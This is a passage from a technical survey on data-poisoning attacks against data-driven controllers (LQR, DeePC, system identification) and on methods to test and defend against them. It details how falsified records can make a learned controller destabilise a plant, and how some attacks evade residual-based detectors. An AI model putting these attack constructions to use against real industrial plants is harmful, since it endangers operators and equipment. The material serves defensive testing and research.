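Digge and colleagues say the recursive attack is hard to detect because its data follow a valid trajectory, but they acknowledge that the shift is relatively large and that the falsified data grow exponentially in their simulation. For the tank with δ = 2 and a pump alternating between +1 and −1, the false levels are 0, 1, 2, 7, 20 and 61 cm, and after ten steps the recorded level is 148 metres above the set level. With δ = −2, the same experiment gave a false level of only −10 cm, so its size depends heavily on the sign of the shift.

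The sign of the shift matters for the reactor too. The printed matrix has eigenvalues of about 1.22, 1.01, 0.60 and 0.42. A shift of −2 changes them to −0.78, −0.99, −1.40 and −1.58, so the false readings can grow about 950-fold in 15 steps. A shift of +2 would let them grow about 40 million-fold. The real reactor is also unstable, but its fastest growth over the same period is about 20-fold.

The negative shift has its own weakness. When a continuous-time plant is sampled at fixed intervals, with the input constant between samples, negative eigenvalues can occur only in equal pairs. The shifted reactor has four different negative eigenvalues, so no real four-state plant sampled this way could have produced the record. King and colleagues' learner has to take a matrix logarithm to recover a continuous-time model, and here no real logarithm exists.

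An attacker can also defeat every stabilising controller without a large shift, by reversing the sign of every level in the tank's file. The data remain consistent and no larger than before, but they now describe a tank with A = 1 and B = −1. Every gain that stabilises this tank lies between 0 and 2, and every such gain destabilises the real one. The value of 2 is therefore a minimum only among falsifications of the form A + δI. The shift works on any controllable plant, but the sign reversal works only on plants like the tank. If a plant is stable on its own, a gain of zero stabilises both the real system and the reversed one.

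Reversed signs would be obvious to anyone who knows that pumping in water raises the level, but a check on the size of the readings would miss them. The shift with δ = 2 leaves the sign of the pump's effect correct but makes the readings enormous, so a size check would catch it and a sign check would not. How easy an attack is to notice depends on what the engineer knows about the plant and looks for. None of these studies tests its false data against a working detector.

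### The same mathematics in defence

A defender can also benefit from making a learner fit the wrong system. In *Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control*, Fotiadis, Kanellopoulos and colleagues (2025) make the adversary the learner. A stable plant is running under its own controller, and the adversary can inject an input into it. The adversary wants the most damaging input, but doesn't know A and must learn from measurements. Its problem is a variant of LQR that maximises the deviations of the state minus a penalty on the size of the attack. As in standard LQR, the solution is a linear gain that comes from a Riccati equation.

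The defender knows the plant and, when it expects the adversary to be recording, adds a feedback Λx to the plant's input. This changes the dynamics from A to A + BΛ, where B describes the defender's actuators, so the adversary learns the best attack on the altered plant. The result doesn't depend on the adversary's learning method because the feedback changes the plant itself, which is also why the eigenvalue shift works against any design method.

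Suppose a plant has one state that decays at rate 1, so that dx/dt = −x + w, and an adversary chooses w to maximise the integral of x² − 2w². The best attack is w = 0.29x. If the defender adds feedback that doubles the decay rate while the adversary collects data, the adversary learns w = 0.13x instead. Once the defender removes the feedback, the learned attack increases the integral of x² by about a third as much as the best attack would have.

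In general, the defender chooses a harmless target gain and looks for the Λ that brings the adversary's gain close to it, with a penalty on the size of Λ. The penalty limits the disturbance to normal operation and helps preserve stability. As in state poisoning, the learner's Riccati equation is a constraint that contains an unknown system matrix. Fotiadis and colleagues show that the solution satisfies a Riccati equation coupled to a second matrix equation. They solve the two equations with an iterative method and prove that it converges under certain conditions. They report that in simulations on a benchmark aircraft model, the deception led adversaries to learn less damaging attacks.

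In this scheme, the adversary's records accurately describe how the plant behaved for a while, so comparing duplicate entries or checking the sensors would reveal nothing. The defender must use real control effort and can change the dynamics only in directions that the actuators reach, whereas someone who edits a file can add δ to every diagonal entry of A. Fotiadis and colleagues note that the same tools would also mislead an ordinary LQR learner, and that misleading such a learner is easier because a maximising adversary's problem can have no finite optimum.

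## Checking an attack against the exact solution

A controller learned for a linear plant is a matrix, sometimes with an offset, so a tester who knows the true A, B, Q and R can calculate exactly what an attack did to it. The tester first compares the learned policy with the target, then finds the eigenvalues of the true closed loop, computes the true running cost, and finally checks whether a smaller attack would have worked. One check can pass while the next fails. The first attack by King and colleagues gave the learner almost exactly the intended gain, but it also made the plant unstable, which only the eigenvalues show.

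### The learned policy and the target

The first check tests whether the attacker got the policy it wanted, so it applies only to attacks with a target policy. It must compare every parameter of the policy. In the vehicle experiment of Ma and colleagues, the attack changed the offset but barely changed the gain, so a test that compared only the gains would pass even if nobody had altered the rewards.

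It is fair to require an exact match when the target is a constraint of the attack, as it is there. Fotiadis and colleagues instead balance closeness to the target against the size of the deception, so their learner should end up near the target but not on it. For such attacks, it is more informative to report, for each entry of the gain, how much of the distance from the clean policy to the target the learner covered. In the car suspension example of King and colleagues, the first entry covered 97% of the distance and the third only 19%, a difference that an average would hide.

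Controllers with similar gains can also behave differently. Gains of −1.95 and −2.05 differ by 0.1, but only the first stabilises the water tank.

### Stability of the true closed loop

The second check is whether the learned controller keeps the plant stable. The tester computes the eigenvalues of A + BK from the true A and B and the learned K, and checks that each has magnitude less than 1.

A closed loop can pass this check and still let deviations grow large before they decay to zero. Suppose the closed loop of a system with two states is the matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5). Both eigenvalues are 0.5, but a deviation of (0, 1) becomes (10, 0.5) after one step. If the cost of each step is the sum of the squared deviations, the total cost from that start is 298, compared with 1.33 for a loop that simply halves both deviations. Mania and colleagues account for this in their bounds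 with a constant that measures how far the powers of the closed-loop matrix can grow before they decay. A tester can capture the same effect by computing the cost.

### The true running cost

The third check answers how much worse off the operator is. For a stable loop, the cost follows from the Lyapunov equation:

P = Q + KᵀRK + (A + BK)ᵀP(A + BK).

Here xᵀPx is the total cost from state x without noise. The equation holds because this total is the cost of the present step plus the total from the next state, (A + BK)x. The equation is linear in P and works for any stabilising gain. When the gain is optimal, P equals the Riccati solution X. Under noise with covariance W, the average cost per step is the trace of PW. For the tank with noise of variance 1, this is P.

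With one state the equation reduces to

P = (Q + K²R) / (1 − (A + BK)²).

False rewards can teach the tank's learner a sluggish gain of −0.2. This formula gives that gain a cost of 1.04/0.36 = 2.889, 79% more than the optimum of 1.618. The table applies the same formula to gains learned from falsified states, which shift the learner's estimate of A but leave its estimate of B correct. The predicted cost is calculated from the learner's own model and, in the second row, from the false weights it would learn from the smallest attack in the 2-norm.

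| Data | Learned gain | True closed loop | Predicted cost | True cost | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −0.618 | 0.382 | 1.618 | 1.618 | 0 |
| False rewards, target −0.2 | −0.200 | 0.800 | 0.41 | 2.889 | 79% |
| A shifted by −0.05 | −0.577 | 0.423 | 1.548 | 1.623 | 0.3% |
| A shifted by −0.1 | −0.538 | 0.462 | 1.484 | 1.640 | 1.3% |
| A shifted by −0.5 | −0.266 | 0.734 | 1.133 | 2.324 | 44% |
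| A shifted by 2 | −2.703 | −1.703 | 9.110 | Unbounded | Unbounded |

The formula gives −4.37 for the last row, but a sum of squares can't be negative. When the loop is unstable, the total cost diverges and the equation no longer describes it. Software that treats the equation as a plain linear system may still return such a number without a warning, which is why the stability check comes first. In larger systems with a positive definite Q, a solution P that is not positive definite indicates the same mistake.

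If the policy has an offset, P alone leaves out the damage the offset does. The tester also has to find the state at which the controlled plant comes to rest and add the cost of staying there. In the vehicle example of Ma and colleagues, the attack hardly changes the gain, so the Lyapunov equation by itself would show almost no excess cost. But the poisoned vehicle rests one unit from the origin, which adds a cost of 0.5 per step, while a correctly controlled vehicle has a cost of only about 0.002 per step from noise. The ratio, more than 200, is so large mainly because the simulated noise is so small. With noise ten times as large, the poisoned cost would be about three times the clean one, but the absolute excess would still be 0.5, so a write-up should give both the ratio and the absolute excess.

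### Why small model errors cost so little

Mania and colleagues derive their result on model error from an exact formula for the excess cost, which they take from Fazel and colleagues. Let K* be the optimal gain and Σ the covariance of the state under the learned controller. Then

excess cost = trace[Σ(K − K*)ᵀ(R + BᵀXB)(K − K*)].

For the tank with a gain of −0.2, Σ is 1/0.36 = 2.778, the gain error is 0.418 and R + BᵀXB is 2.618. The product 2.778 × 0.418² × 2.618 is 1.271, which equals 2.889 − 1.618. Computing the excess both ways is a quick test for bugs.

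The gain error enters the formula squared because the cost is flat at its minimum. For small model errors, the gain error is roughly proportional to the model error. Shifting A by −0.05 moves the tank's gain by 0.041, and shifting it by −0.1 moves the gain by 0.080. The excess costs are 0.0053 and 0.0215, so doubling the shift increases the excess cost by a factor of about four.

The rule becomes less accurate as the shift grows. A shift of −0.5 is five times as large as one of −0.1, so the rule predicts 25 times the increase in cost, but the actual increase is 33 times as large. The gain error grows by a factor of less than five, but the slower loop lets noise accumulate, which makes Σ 1.7 times as large. As the loop approaches instability, Σ grows without limit and the rule fails.

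Reporting only the change in the gain can therefore exaggerate the harm. The shift of −0.1 changes the tank's gain by 13% but raises its cost by only 1.3%. An attacker who can make only small changes to the apparent dynamics of a plant like the tank will do the operator little harm.

This calculation is needed because the theorem's guarantee covers a much narrower range of model errors than the range in which the rule works. With the tank's numbers, the general theorem of Mania and colleagues bounds the excess by about 1.35 million times the square of a quantity at least as large as the model error. The true factor is about 2. The theorem also requires the bound to be below the variance of the noise, which limits it to model errors under 0.0009. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) uses another quadratic bound, which applies to errors of up to 1/(256‖X‖⁵),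 or 0.00035 for the tank.

Some dependence on the system is unavoidable. Mania and colleagues give the example of a plant with A = 1 and a very small B. An estimate of B = 0 is almost correct, but no controller can stabilise the estimated plant, so its Riccati equation has no suitable solution.

### Whether a smaller attack exists

The final check is on the attack cost. If a solver stopped before finding the lowest-cost attack, the published cost is too high and makes the learner look harder to poison than it is.

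For some attacks, a short calculation proves that nothing smaller would work. In the earlier example with four records, write ℓ₁ to ℓ₄ for the recorded costs. The learner's least-squares estimates satisfy

Q − 0.05R = 0.62ℓ₁ − 0.43ℓ₂ + 0.19ℓ₃ + 0.19ℓ₄.

The expression equals 0.95 under the true costs and must equal 0 for the target gain of −0.2. Its four coefficients have a 2-norm of 0.801, so a change to the costs with a 2-norm of c moves the expression by at most 0.801c. Any successful attack must therefore have a 2-norm of at least 0.95/0.801 ≈ 1.19, and the best attack in that example has exactly this size. For the 1-norm, dividing 0.95 by the largest coefficient, 0.62, gives the minimum of 1.53.

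Convex solvers typically compute a lower bound of this kind, called the dual value, along with the solution. No other attack on the same problem can reduce the attack cost by more than the difference between that cost and the dual value. Ma and colleagues report their attack costs without the dual value.

An upper bound needs no solver at all. Ma and colleagues prove that their attack problem has a solution whenever the target is the best policy for some cost function of the attacker's with an admissible weight on effort. The attacker can replace every recorded reward with the one that this cost function would have produced. In the four-record example, that is the attack that keeps R at 1, with a 2-norm of 1.65. If a solver returns a more expensive attack than this, or finds the problem infeasible, something has gone wrong. (The printed construction sets each reward equal to the attacker's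 cost, when it should be minus the cost. A learner without constraints would fit −Q and −R to the numbers as printed.)

Attacks on recorded states or outputs usually lead to non-convex problems, where the dual value can be well below the size of the smallest attack. The algorithm of Russo and Proutiere stops when an iteration improves the attacker's objective by less than a set tolerance, so it may stop only because progress is slow. They also point out that varied data can make the gradient so small that a gradient search struggles to find a useful change. A stalled search could therefore be mistaken for evidence that the learner is robust.

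The tester can partly address this by running the search from many starting points, or by starting the search for a large budget from the solution for a smaller one, so that the attacker's objective cannot get worse as the budget grows. The tester can also compare the result with a simpler attack that has an exact solution. In virtual reference feedback tuning, the fitted parameters θ depend linearly on the recorded inputs. If least squares fits Φθ to those inputs, the smallest input change in the 2-norm that moves the parameters by Δθ is ΦΔθ. A search that may also alter the outputs has failed if it needs a larger input change to move the parameters by the same amount.

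Russo and Proutiere also give a limit on how far any attack within a budget can move the parameters. It holds when the attacker changes only inputs, so this check can use it as a ceiling in that case. The proof has a gap when the attacker changes outputs, because it assumes in effect that the attack never makes the data less varied. Suppose a controller predicts the input by multiplying the output by its one parameter, and the only record has an output of 1 and an input of 1. The parameter is 1. If the attacker changes the output to 0.01, the parameter becomes 100, although the limit allows it to move by only 0.99.

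Reducing the variation in the data is a natural strategy for an attacker. *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems* (Russo, 2022) concludes that an attacker who wants a large error in a least-squares model should make the experiment look less exploratory.

### Two baselines

The excess cost of a controller learned from poisoned data can be computed exactly, but some of it comes from errors the learner makes because the data are noisy. Random corruption of the data might also have done as much harm as the attack. A test therefore needs to compare this excess cost with the learner's excess cost on clean data and on randomly corrupted data.

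Russo gives a formula that separates noise from attack in the estimated model. Let W be the noise in the experiment, ΔD and ΔS the attacker's changes to the matrices D and S, and D̃⁺ the right inverse of the altered D. Then

error in [Â B̂] = (W + ΔW)D̃⁺, with ΔW = ΔS − [A B]ΔD.

ΔW is the part of the falsification that is inconsistent with the true dynamics. If an attacker changed the states to those the plant would have reached from another starting level, ΔW would be zero. In the earlier attack on the tank's two transitions, the attacker recorded 0.5 instead of 1 and 0.3 instead of 0. The first outcome is 0.5 too low, and the second is 0.8 too high for its false starting level, so ΔW is (−0.5, 0.8). Multiplying by D̃⁺ gives errors of 0.6 in A and −0.5 in B. With no noise, the whole error is due to the attack. In a noisy simulation, the tester knows W and can compute the errors from noise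 and from the attack separately, though both depend on the altered data through D̃⁺.

In the vehicle experiment, the main entries of the gain computed from the true model are −1.32 and −2.39. The learner's estimates from clean data are between −1.31 and −1.35 for the first and about −2.41 for the second. Estimation error alone therefore moves these entries by up to 0.03, far more than the attack did. But estimation error moves the offset by only about 0.00005, so it can't explain the poisoned offset of 1.35.

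The clean excess cost should also shrink as the experiment gets longer. In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, the leading terms of the bound for a certainty-equivalent learner fall in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of recorded trajectories. Their size depends on how well the data determine each parameter and how sensitive the cost is to errors in it. If the clean excess falls in this way and the poisoned excess levels off, more data will not remove the effect of an attack with that budget.

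For the random baseline, the tester corrupts the same fields by the same amount, but at random. One simple way to do this is to shuffle the attacker's own changes among the records and randomly flip their signs. This preserves the number of altered entries and the 1-norm, 2-norm and maximum norm of the changes. The tester should repeat this many times and report the spread of the results.

The longer the record, the weaker random corruption should be compared with the best attack. If an estimate depends linearly on N recorded values, the root-mean-square shift from a random change is 1/√N of the shift from the best attack with the same 2-norm. For the 400 rewards in the vehicle experiment, that is one twentieth. Ma and colleagues do not report a random-corruption baseline, which would have strengthened their case with little extra work.

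Random corruption can still do damage. Russo simulates the system x(t+1) = 0.7x(t) + 0.5u(t) + noise and replaces the recorded inputs with fresh random numbers from the same distribution. The false inputs are unrelated to the states, so the estimate of B goes to zero as the record grows. With unit weights, an LQR learner would then apply no control, and its cost would be 27% above the optimum. The change to the recorded inputs is about 1.4 times as large as the inputs themselves, and an attacker who can make changes that large doesn't need to optimise them to do damage.

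### What deep reinforcement learning has to estimate

With deep reinforcement learning, testers can usually only estimate what these equations give exactly. Because training a neural network policy depends on random starting weights and exploration, they train it several times with different seeds, run each policy in a simulator and average the rewards. They can compare the network's actions with the target policy only in the states they sample. A plant that stays under control for 1,000 simulated steps may still fail later.

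The uncertainty can be large even when every run gives the same result. If an attack succeeds with all 20 seeds tested, its true failure rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

Simulation is an inefficient way to measure small differences in cost, even for the tank. Under the optimal gain and Gaussian noise, the average cost over 10,000 steps has a standard error of 1.6%. Shifting A by −0.1 adds only 1.3% to the cost, which is less than that error. The Lyapunov equation gives this increase without any sampling. Simulation is still useful for testing the tester's own code, because the average cost over a long run should agree with the exact cost to within its standard error.

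### How the checks go wrong

The most serious mistake is to evaluate the learned controller on the model it came from. The destabilising controllers in the noise-free simulations of Digge and colleagues would have passed such a test, because they bring the state of the apparent system to zero. The estimated model can also make a harmful attack look like an improvement. In the tank's table, when A is shifted by −0.5, the learner predicts a cost 30% below the true optimum, while the real cost is 44% above it. A researcher running a simulation should use the true A and B for the evaluation. An operator with a real plant doesn't have them, and needs fresh data that the attacker could not reach.

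Overlooking the discount factor can make a correct result look wrong or an unstable loop look acceptable. For the vehicle of Ma and colleagues, solving the Riccati equation without the discount gives a gain of about (−2.64, −3.16) on position and velocity, while the published gain is (−1.32, −2.39). The discounted Lyapunov equation multiplies its last term by γ, so its solution can be finite even when the state grows. In the earlier example of a correct but unstable controller, x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) with γ = 0.2, the discounted cost is only 2.236 times the square of the starting state. A finite discounted cost is therefore not evidence of stability, and costs are comparable only if they use the same discount.

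A third mistake is to treat the optimum of a surrogate problem as the optimum of the real one. A surrogate that is stricter than the real problem, such as Ma and colleagues' convex surrogate, can exclude smaller attacks or have no solution at all. In their toy example, a learner minimises (a + 3)² over non-negative a and picks a = 0. The surrogate requires the unrestricted minimiser, a = −3, to be non-negative, so it has no solution. In general, then, a surrogate's failure to find an attack does not prove that the learner is safe. The dual value has the same limitation, because a gap of zero shows only that the solver found the smallest attack the surrogate allows.

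Sign conventions also cause errors. Many papers and software packages write the controller as u = −Kx, so they would give the tank's optimal gain as +0.618. A tester who inserts that number into A + BK gets a closed-loop value of 1.618 and wrongly concludes that the optimal controller is unstable.

### A factor of two in a published gain

The gain formula of Ma and colleagues doesn't match their printed cost, which has a factor of one half on the state term only. Recalculating the vehicle's gain with Q = I and R = 0.1I shows whether they used the formula or the printed cost.

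The two coordinates of the vehicle don't affect each other, so solving the problem for one position and one velocity is enough. The matrix A then has rows (1, 0.1) and (0, 0.95), B is (0, 0.1), and γ is 0.9.

| Calculation | Gain on position | Gain on velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Published by Ma and colleagues | −1.32 | −2.39 |
| Their gain formula with R = 0.1 | −1.32 | −2.39 |
| The cost as printed, equivalent to R = 0.2 | −0.92 | −1.66 |

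The published gain matches the formula but not the printed cost because of an error in the appendix. The derivation there factors one half out of the terms that are quadratic in the input but does not double R.

This mismatch could easily mislead someone trying to reproduce the work. A tester who implements the printed cost correctly gets a gain about 30% smaller than the published one and may look for a bug that isn't there. If the tester instead takes the published gain as the optimum but scores it with the printed cost, they find an excess cost of about 2.7% from the vehicle's starting position and velocity, even though the data are clean. They could easily blame that excess on estimation error or an attack.

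The error in the gain formula doesn't affect the result of the attack, because the learner and the attacker use the same formula and the learned policy therefore matches the target. The false destination doesn't depend on the weight on effort, because a vehicle at rest there needs no force. The attack cost of 0.73 is valid for the learner Ma and colleagues used. A learner with the corrected formula would have a different target gain and might need a slightly different minimum change to its rewards.

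## Testing detection and defences

To test a defence, the tester sets a budget for the corruption and checks what the learned controller does under every corruption within it. The defence passes if the true closed loop is always stable or, more strictly, if the excess cost stays below a stated bound. The tester also has to report the excess cost that the defence causes on clean data. Otherwise a defence could pass by ignoring the data. For example, if the plant is stable on its own, a defence that always chooses a gain of zero keeps the closed loop stable under every attack.

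Suppose an engineer estimates A = 1 and B = 1 for a tank from a data file, but an attacker may have shifted the estimate of A by up to 0.5 in either direction. The real A is then between 0.5 and 1.5. The usual gain of −0.618 stabilises every tank in this range, but at A = 1.5 its cost is 6.22, compared with an optimum of 2.63. A gain of −1 keeps the cost at or below 2.67 over the whole range, and no other fixed gain has a lower worst-case cost. If the file was not poisoned, the cost with this gain is 2, which is 24% above the optimum of 1.618.

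A test that attacks only one plant can make such a defence look pointless. If the real tank has A = 1 and the attacker shifts the apparent A by up to 0.5, the cautious engineer's worst cost is 4.33, while the ordinary LQR learner's is 2.32. The defence's guarantee covers every plant that could have produced the file, so a tester has to vary the plant as well as the attack.

### Tests on the residuals

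Missing attacks that hardly raise the running cost does little harm, but a detector must not raise too many false alarms on clean files. Tests from supervised learning often assume that records are independent, which Russo notes is generally false for dynamical systems. Each tank level depends on the one before, so a clean record can stay above the set level for a while. Suppose the closed loop multiplies deviations by 0.8 at each step, and a detector checks whether the average of a long record differs from zero. If the detector treats the readings as independent, it underestimates the standard error by a factor of three. A test designed for a 5% false alarm rate then raises an alarm on about half of all clean files.

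The noise that drives the system can be independent from step to step even though the states aren't. A detector can therefore fit a model by least squares and test the residuals, which are the differences between the observed next states and the model's predictions. In a long clean record, the residuals are close to the noise.

Russo proves that changes to the data can only raise the expected sum of squared residuals if they don't depend on the noise. The detector raises an alarm if the sum is too large or too small for the known noise level. In a simulation with four states and 200 samples, this test easily detected attacks with small budgets. The proof doesn't cover changes that depend on the noise, which an attacker who has the file can make, but Russo's simulations suggest that the test still works against them.

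The order of the residuals can also help reveal poisoning. If an attacker raises one reading of the tank's level by 0.5, then, measured against the true model, the residual of the transition ending at that reading rises by 0.5 and the next residual falls by 0.5. Many such changes make neighbouring residuals correlated. A detector can add up the squared correlations over several time lags and compare the total with the value expected for independent noise.

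Engineers can also test the recorded inputs, because they know how the inputs were generated. A test of the inputs' distribution won't detect an attacker who replaces them with fresh random numbers from the same distribution. Russo detects this attack with an F-test of whether the inputs help to predict the next state. With 1,000 samples, the test statistic was 233 on clean data and 0.15 on poisoned data. Values below about 3.9 are consistent with an input that has no effect, so an engineer who gets such a value and knows that the pump works has reason to suspect that the data file was altered.

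Residual tests only detect data that no linear model fits well. The eigenvalue shift of Digge and colleagues adds a multiple of the starting state to each outcome, and a linear model can fit that change perfectly. If the file consists of separate transitions, the residuals are exactly the same as before the attack. An engineer needs other knowledge to notice the attack, such as how fast a tank can fill. More generally, an attacker can evade an alarm that depends on a single known statistic. Russo recommends combining prior knowledge of the plant with statistical tests that don't rely on that knowledge. Adding tests increases the chance of a false alarm. Four independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, together flag 19% of clean files.

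### Limits of detection from the file alone

In *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*, Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026) ask what an operator can still do if nothing limits the size of the attack. Their plant is linear and free of noise, and its sensors measure linear combinations of the state that the operator doesn't know. The records of the inputs and of some sensors are protected, for example by encryption, and the operator knows which ones. The attacker knows everything about the plant and can rewrite the remaining records at will.

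Under these assumptions, no detector can reliably tell clean files from poisoned ones using the file alone. Suppose the tank has two sensors, only the first one's record is protected, and the file contains the same numbers for both. If the second sensor measures the level in centimetres, as the first does, the file can be clean. But the second sensor may report twice the level, and the attacker may have subtracted the first sensor's readings from the second's. The file is the same in both cases, so any detector must give the same answer.

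Knowing that the attacker altered only a few sensors doesn't help, because the engineer has to use the same file to learn how each sensor's reading depends on the state. If the engineer already knew that relationship, spare sensors could reveal a false reading. The theorem rules out only guaranteed detection, so detectors can still be useful. Residual tests can catch clumsy attacks, and an engineer who knows the second sensor's units can tell the two cases apart.

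Shinohara and colleagues also prove that unprotected records cannot improve a worst-case guarantee. Any plant that fits the protected records also fits the whole file, since some attack could explain the rest. If the tank has only one sensor and its record is unprotected, every A and B fits the file, and no controller can be guaranteed to work. A worst-case defence therefore needs either protected data or a limit on the attack. But discarding the unprotected records is optimal only in the worst case. When sensors are noisy and an attack is unlikely, discarding them reduces accuracy on clean data.

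A third result concerns hard limits. Suppose the second sensor's reading must never exceed 5. The file is consistent with a sensor that reports the level itself and with one that reports ten times the level, so a level of 1 cm could give a reading of 1 or 10. The real plant may stay within the limit, but nobody can prove that from the file. Shinohara and colleagues conclude that operators should protect the records of every sensor that has a hard limit.

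### Repairing the file with fresh measurements

Their defence, Secure DeePC, extends data-enabled predictive control (DeePC), a form of model predictive control that uses no explicit model. Like the direct LQR methods, DeePC makes predictions by mixing stretches of recorded data. At each step, it finds the mixture that matches the latest inputs and readings and has the lowest quadratic cost over the next few steps.

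Secure DeePC begins with only the protected records and adds a small random signal to the input. It also collects fresh measurements from all the sensors. Shinohara and colleagues assume these measurements are free of attacks. If the protected sensors determine the state, every unprotected reading is a fixed linear function of recent inputs and protected readings. The controller estimates this function from the fresh data and applies it to the protected part of the old file to calculate what the unprotected sensors should have recorded. In the two-sensor tank, fresh readings of 1 and 2 would show that the second sensor reports twice the level. Subtracting the calculated readings from the stored ones reveals the attack. The controller then switches to ordinary DeePC with the repaired file.

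This doesn't contradict the theorem on detection, because the fresh measurements add information. Shinohara and colleagues prove that, with probability one, the controller matches model predictive control with the true model after a finite time, if the controller's optimisation problem has a solution at the switch and at every later step.

They tested the method on a simulated pendulum balanced on a cart, with 120 recorded samples. The records of the cart's position and the pendulum's angle were protected, and the attack subtracted the position from the cart's recorded velocity. In all 20 trials, DeePC with a standard form of regularisation diverged when it used the poisoned file. A version that used only the protected records followed its reference well but broke the limit on velocity. Secure DeePC broke that limit slightly at the start, because it doesn't enforce the limit until it has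 repaired the file. After that, it respected every limit.

A test of this defence should also compare it with discarding the old file. With the simulation's settings, 39 steps (3.9 seconds) of fresh data are enough for the repair, while a new file for DeePC would need at least 67 steps, so the repair saves about three seconds. Old data is more useful when noise means new experiments must be longer, but the repair is then no longer exact, and Shinohara and colleagues leave that case to future work.

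### Hiding the inputs and testing for bias

An attacker who replaces the readings with those of an invented plant has to know the inputs, because the false readings must respond to them. Anand therefore recommends protecting the channel that carries the inputs, for example with encryption. This defence depends on keeping the inputs secret, whereas Secure DeePC still works if the attacker knows them, as long as the attacker can't change them.

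Hiding the inputs doesn't stop an attacker from adding a constant bias to every reading. To detect this bias, Anand proposes giving a stable plant a brief pulse before the experiment and waiting for it to settle. If a leaking tank's deviation halves at each step, 1 cm shrinks to about 0.001 cm after ten steps, so a measured deviation that settles at 10 cm must be false.

The pulse test needs a stable plant, but a bias can do the most damage to an unstable one, such as the heat source that drifts by 1% per step without cooling. A bias acts like an imaginary free input in the direct LQR method, so the method would leave the cooling off and the temperature would drift without limit. A simple remedy for both kinds of plant is to fit a constant term along with A and B. The constant absorbs the bias, and the estimates of A and B are then exact if the data are varied and noise-free. This adds one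 more parameter to estimate for each state.

### Regularisation

*BADControl* (Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack that makes the learned controller amplify disturbances at one frequency. For example, a gain of −1.9 in the tank makes the closed loop −0.9, which is stable. A constant disturbance then moves the level by only about half the disturbance's size, but one that changes sign at every step is amplified tenfold. Such a fault can go unnoticed until someone produces a disturbance at that frequency, as the attackers did in the paper's driving trials.

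They measure the damage by the peak amplification over all frequencies, in decibels (dB). At 0 dB a disturbance keeps its size, and at 20 dB it grows tenfold. Their first defence is regularisation, which adds a penalty to the learner's objective to make the result less sensitive to details of the data. They test it on LQR controllers and on PID controllers, which respond to an error, its sum over time and its rate of change.

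| Poisoned controller | Peak without regularisation | Peak with regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, PID | 3.3 dB | 0.93 dB |
| Cruise control, LQR | 14.31 dB | 14.31 dB |
| Lane keeping, PID | 7.96 dB | 3.67 dB |
| Lane keeping, LQR | 5.44 dB | 0 dB |

For the lane-keeping LQR controller, the peak fell from a factor of 1.87 to 1, the same as with clean data. For the cruise-control LQR controller, none of the penalty weights tested, from 0.01 to 100, brought the peak below a factor of 5.2.

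The penalty affects the PID and LQR designs differently because it acts on different quantities. In the PID design, it acts on the controller's own parameters, so a heavy enough penalty pushes them all to zero and makes the controller immune to the data but useless. In the LQR design, it acts on the mixing matrix G, so a heavy penalty only leads to the certainty-equivalent gain for the same poisoned file. That gain is optimal for the plant the file describes, even if it is the wrong plant.

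The tank with its apparent A shifted by 2 is an extreme case. Its noise-free file fits the false model perfectly, and every mixture that produces a given gain predicts the same closed loop. The learner so picks a gain of −2.70 whatever the penalty, which makes the real tank unstable. Regularisation can therefore undo damage that arises when the learner exploits noise in the data, but it can't correct a false model.

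The reported peaks are also optimistic, because they are the lowest over all the weights tried, and a defender who doesn't know the attack cannot choose the weight this way. The peak amplification also doesn't measure how much regularisation raises the running cost on clean data. The lane-keeping figures may contain an error. Another table in the paper gives 7.96 dB for the poisoned lane-keeping LQR controller, which is the value listed above for PID. If the two rows are swapped, regularisation reduced the LQR peak only from 7.96 to 3.67 dB.

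### Designing for every plant that fits the data

Burbano and colleagues' second defence, for LQR controllers, has a guarantee that holds if the attacker changed no entry in the file by more than ε. The learner minimises the ordinary cost for the recorded data, but only among gains that keep the peak amplification below a limit γ for every plant that could have produced the file within that bound. Such a gain also stabilises all those plants.

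This amounts to infinitely many constraints, one for each possible plant. To make the problem solvable, Burbano and colleagues first replace the limit on each entry with a limit on the total squared change. The possible pairs of A and B are then those that satisfy a single quadratic matrix inequality. The matrix S-lemma turns the requirement that all of these pairs respect γ into one linear matrix inequality, which a semidefinite program can handle. In the simpler case of ordinary quadratic functions f and g, we can prove that f is non-negative wherever g is by finding a non-negative number ν such that f − νg is non-negative everywhere.

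Kaminaga and Sasahara (2025), in *Data Informativity under Data Perturbation*, developed the version of the lemma used here. They look for one gain and one matrix P such that xᵀPx shrinks at every step for every possible plant. Earlier versions of the lemma required the set of possible plants to have a particular bounded shape, an assumption that can fail if the data are weak compared with the possible changes. The new version doesn't need this assumption. In such cases the program has no solution, so the engineer knows not to rely on the file.

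Sometimes no design can guarantee stability. If the attacker could have shifted the tank's apparent A by 1 or more in either direction, the file is consistent with both A = 0 and A = 2. The gain must be between −1 and 1 to stabilise the first and between −3 and −1 to stabilise the second, so no gain stabilises both.

The guarantee can also be too conservative. For four states, one input and 200 steps, the limit on the total squared change would allow a single entry to change by more than 40 times ε. The program therefore protects against attacks the assumed attacker can't make, and may reject gains that are safe. A longer recording doesn't solve this, because the permitted total grows in proportion to its length, just as the sum of the squared data does. Unlike random noise, deliberate changes to every entry need not average out over a long recording.

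The robust design worked for the cruise-control LQR controller, where regularisation had failed. Its frequency response stayed very close to the original clean-data controller's, whether or not the attacker had poisoned the training file. This suggests that the robust design loses little performance on clean data, but solving the Lyapunov equation would give the exact loss.

An online learner can allow for false data in a similar way. Chekan and Langbort (2020), in *Regret Bounds for LQ Adaptive Control Under Database Attacks*, consider an LQR learner that sees the current state correctly but learns from a database that an attacker has altered. The learner keeps a set of plausible models, which Chekan and Langbort enlarge to allow for the alterations. This guarantees that regret grows no faster than linearly, whereas the original algorithm does much worse. Linear regret would be poor on clean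 data, but it is still a useful guarantee under a lasting attack because it bounds the average excess cost per step.

### Estimating the plant from partly false records

Robust system identification is designed to recover the correct model from corrupted data. Least squares works poorly for this because a single large false value can dominate the fit. A common alternative is to minimise the ℓ1 norm of the errors.

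Suppose B is known for the tank, and five records start from levels of 1, 2, −1, 3 and −2. An attacker adds 10 to the outcome of the record that starts at 3. Least squares then estimates A as 2.58, but minimising the absolute errors gives exactly 1, the correct value. This second method takes a weighted median of the values of A implied by each record, with weights equal to the sizes of the starting levels. It gives the correct value if the accurate records have more than half the total weight, and here they have 6 out of 9.

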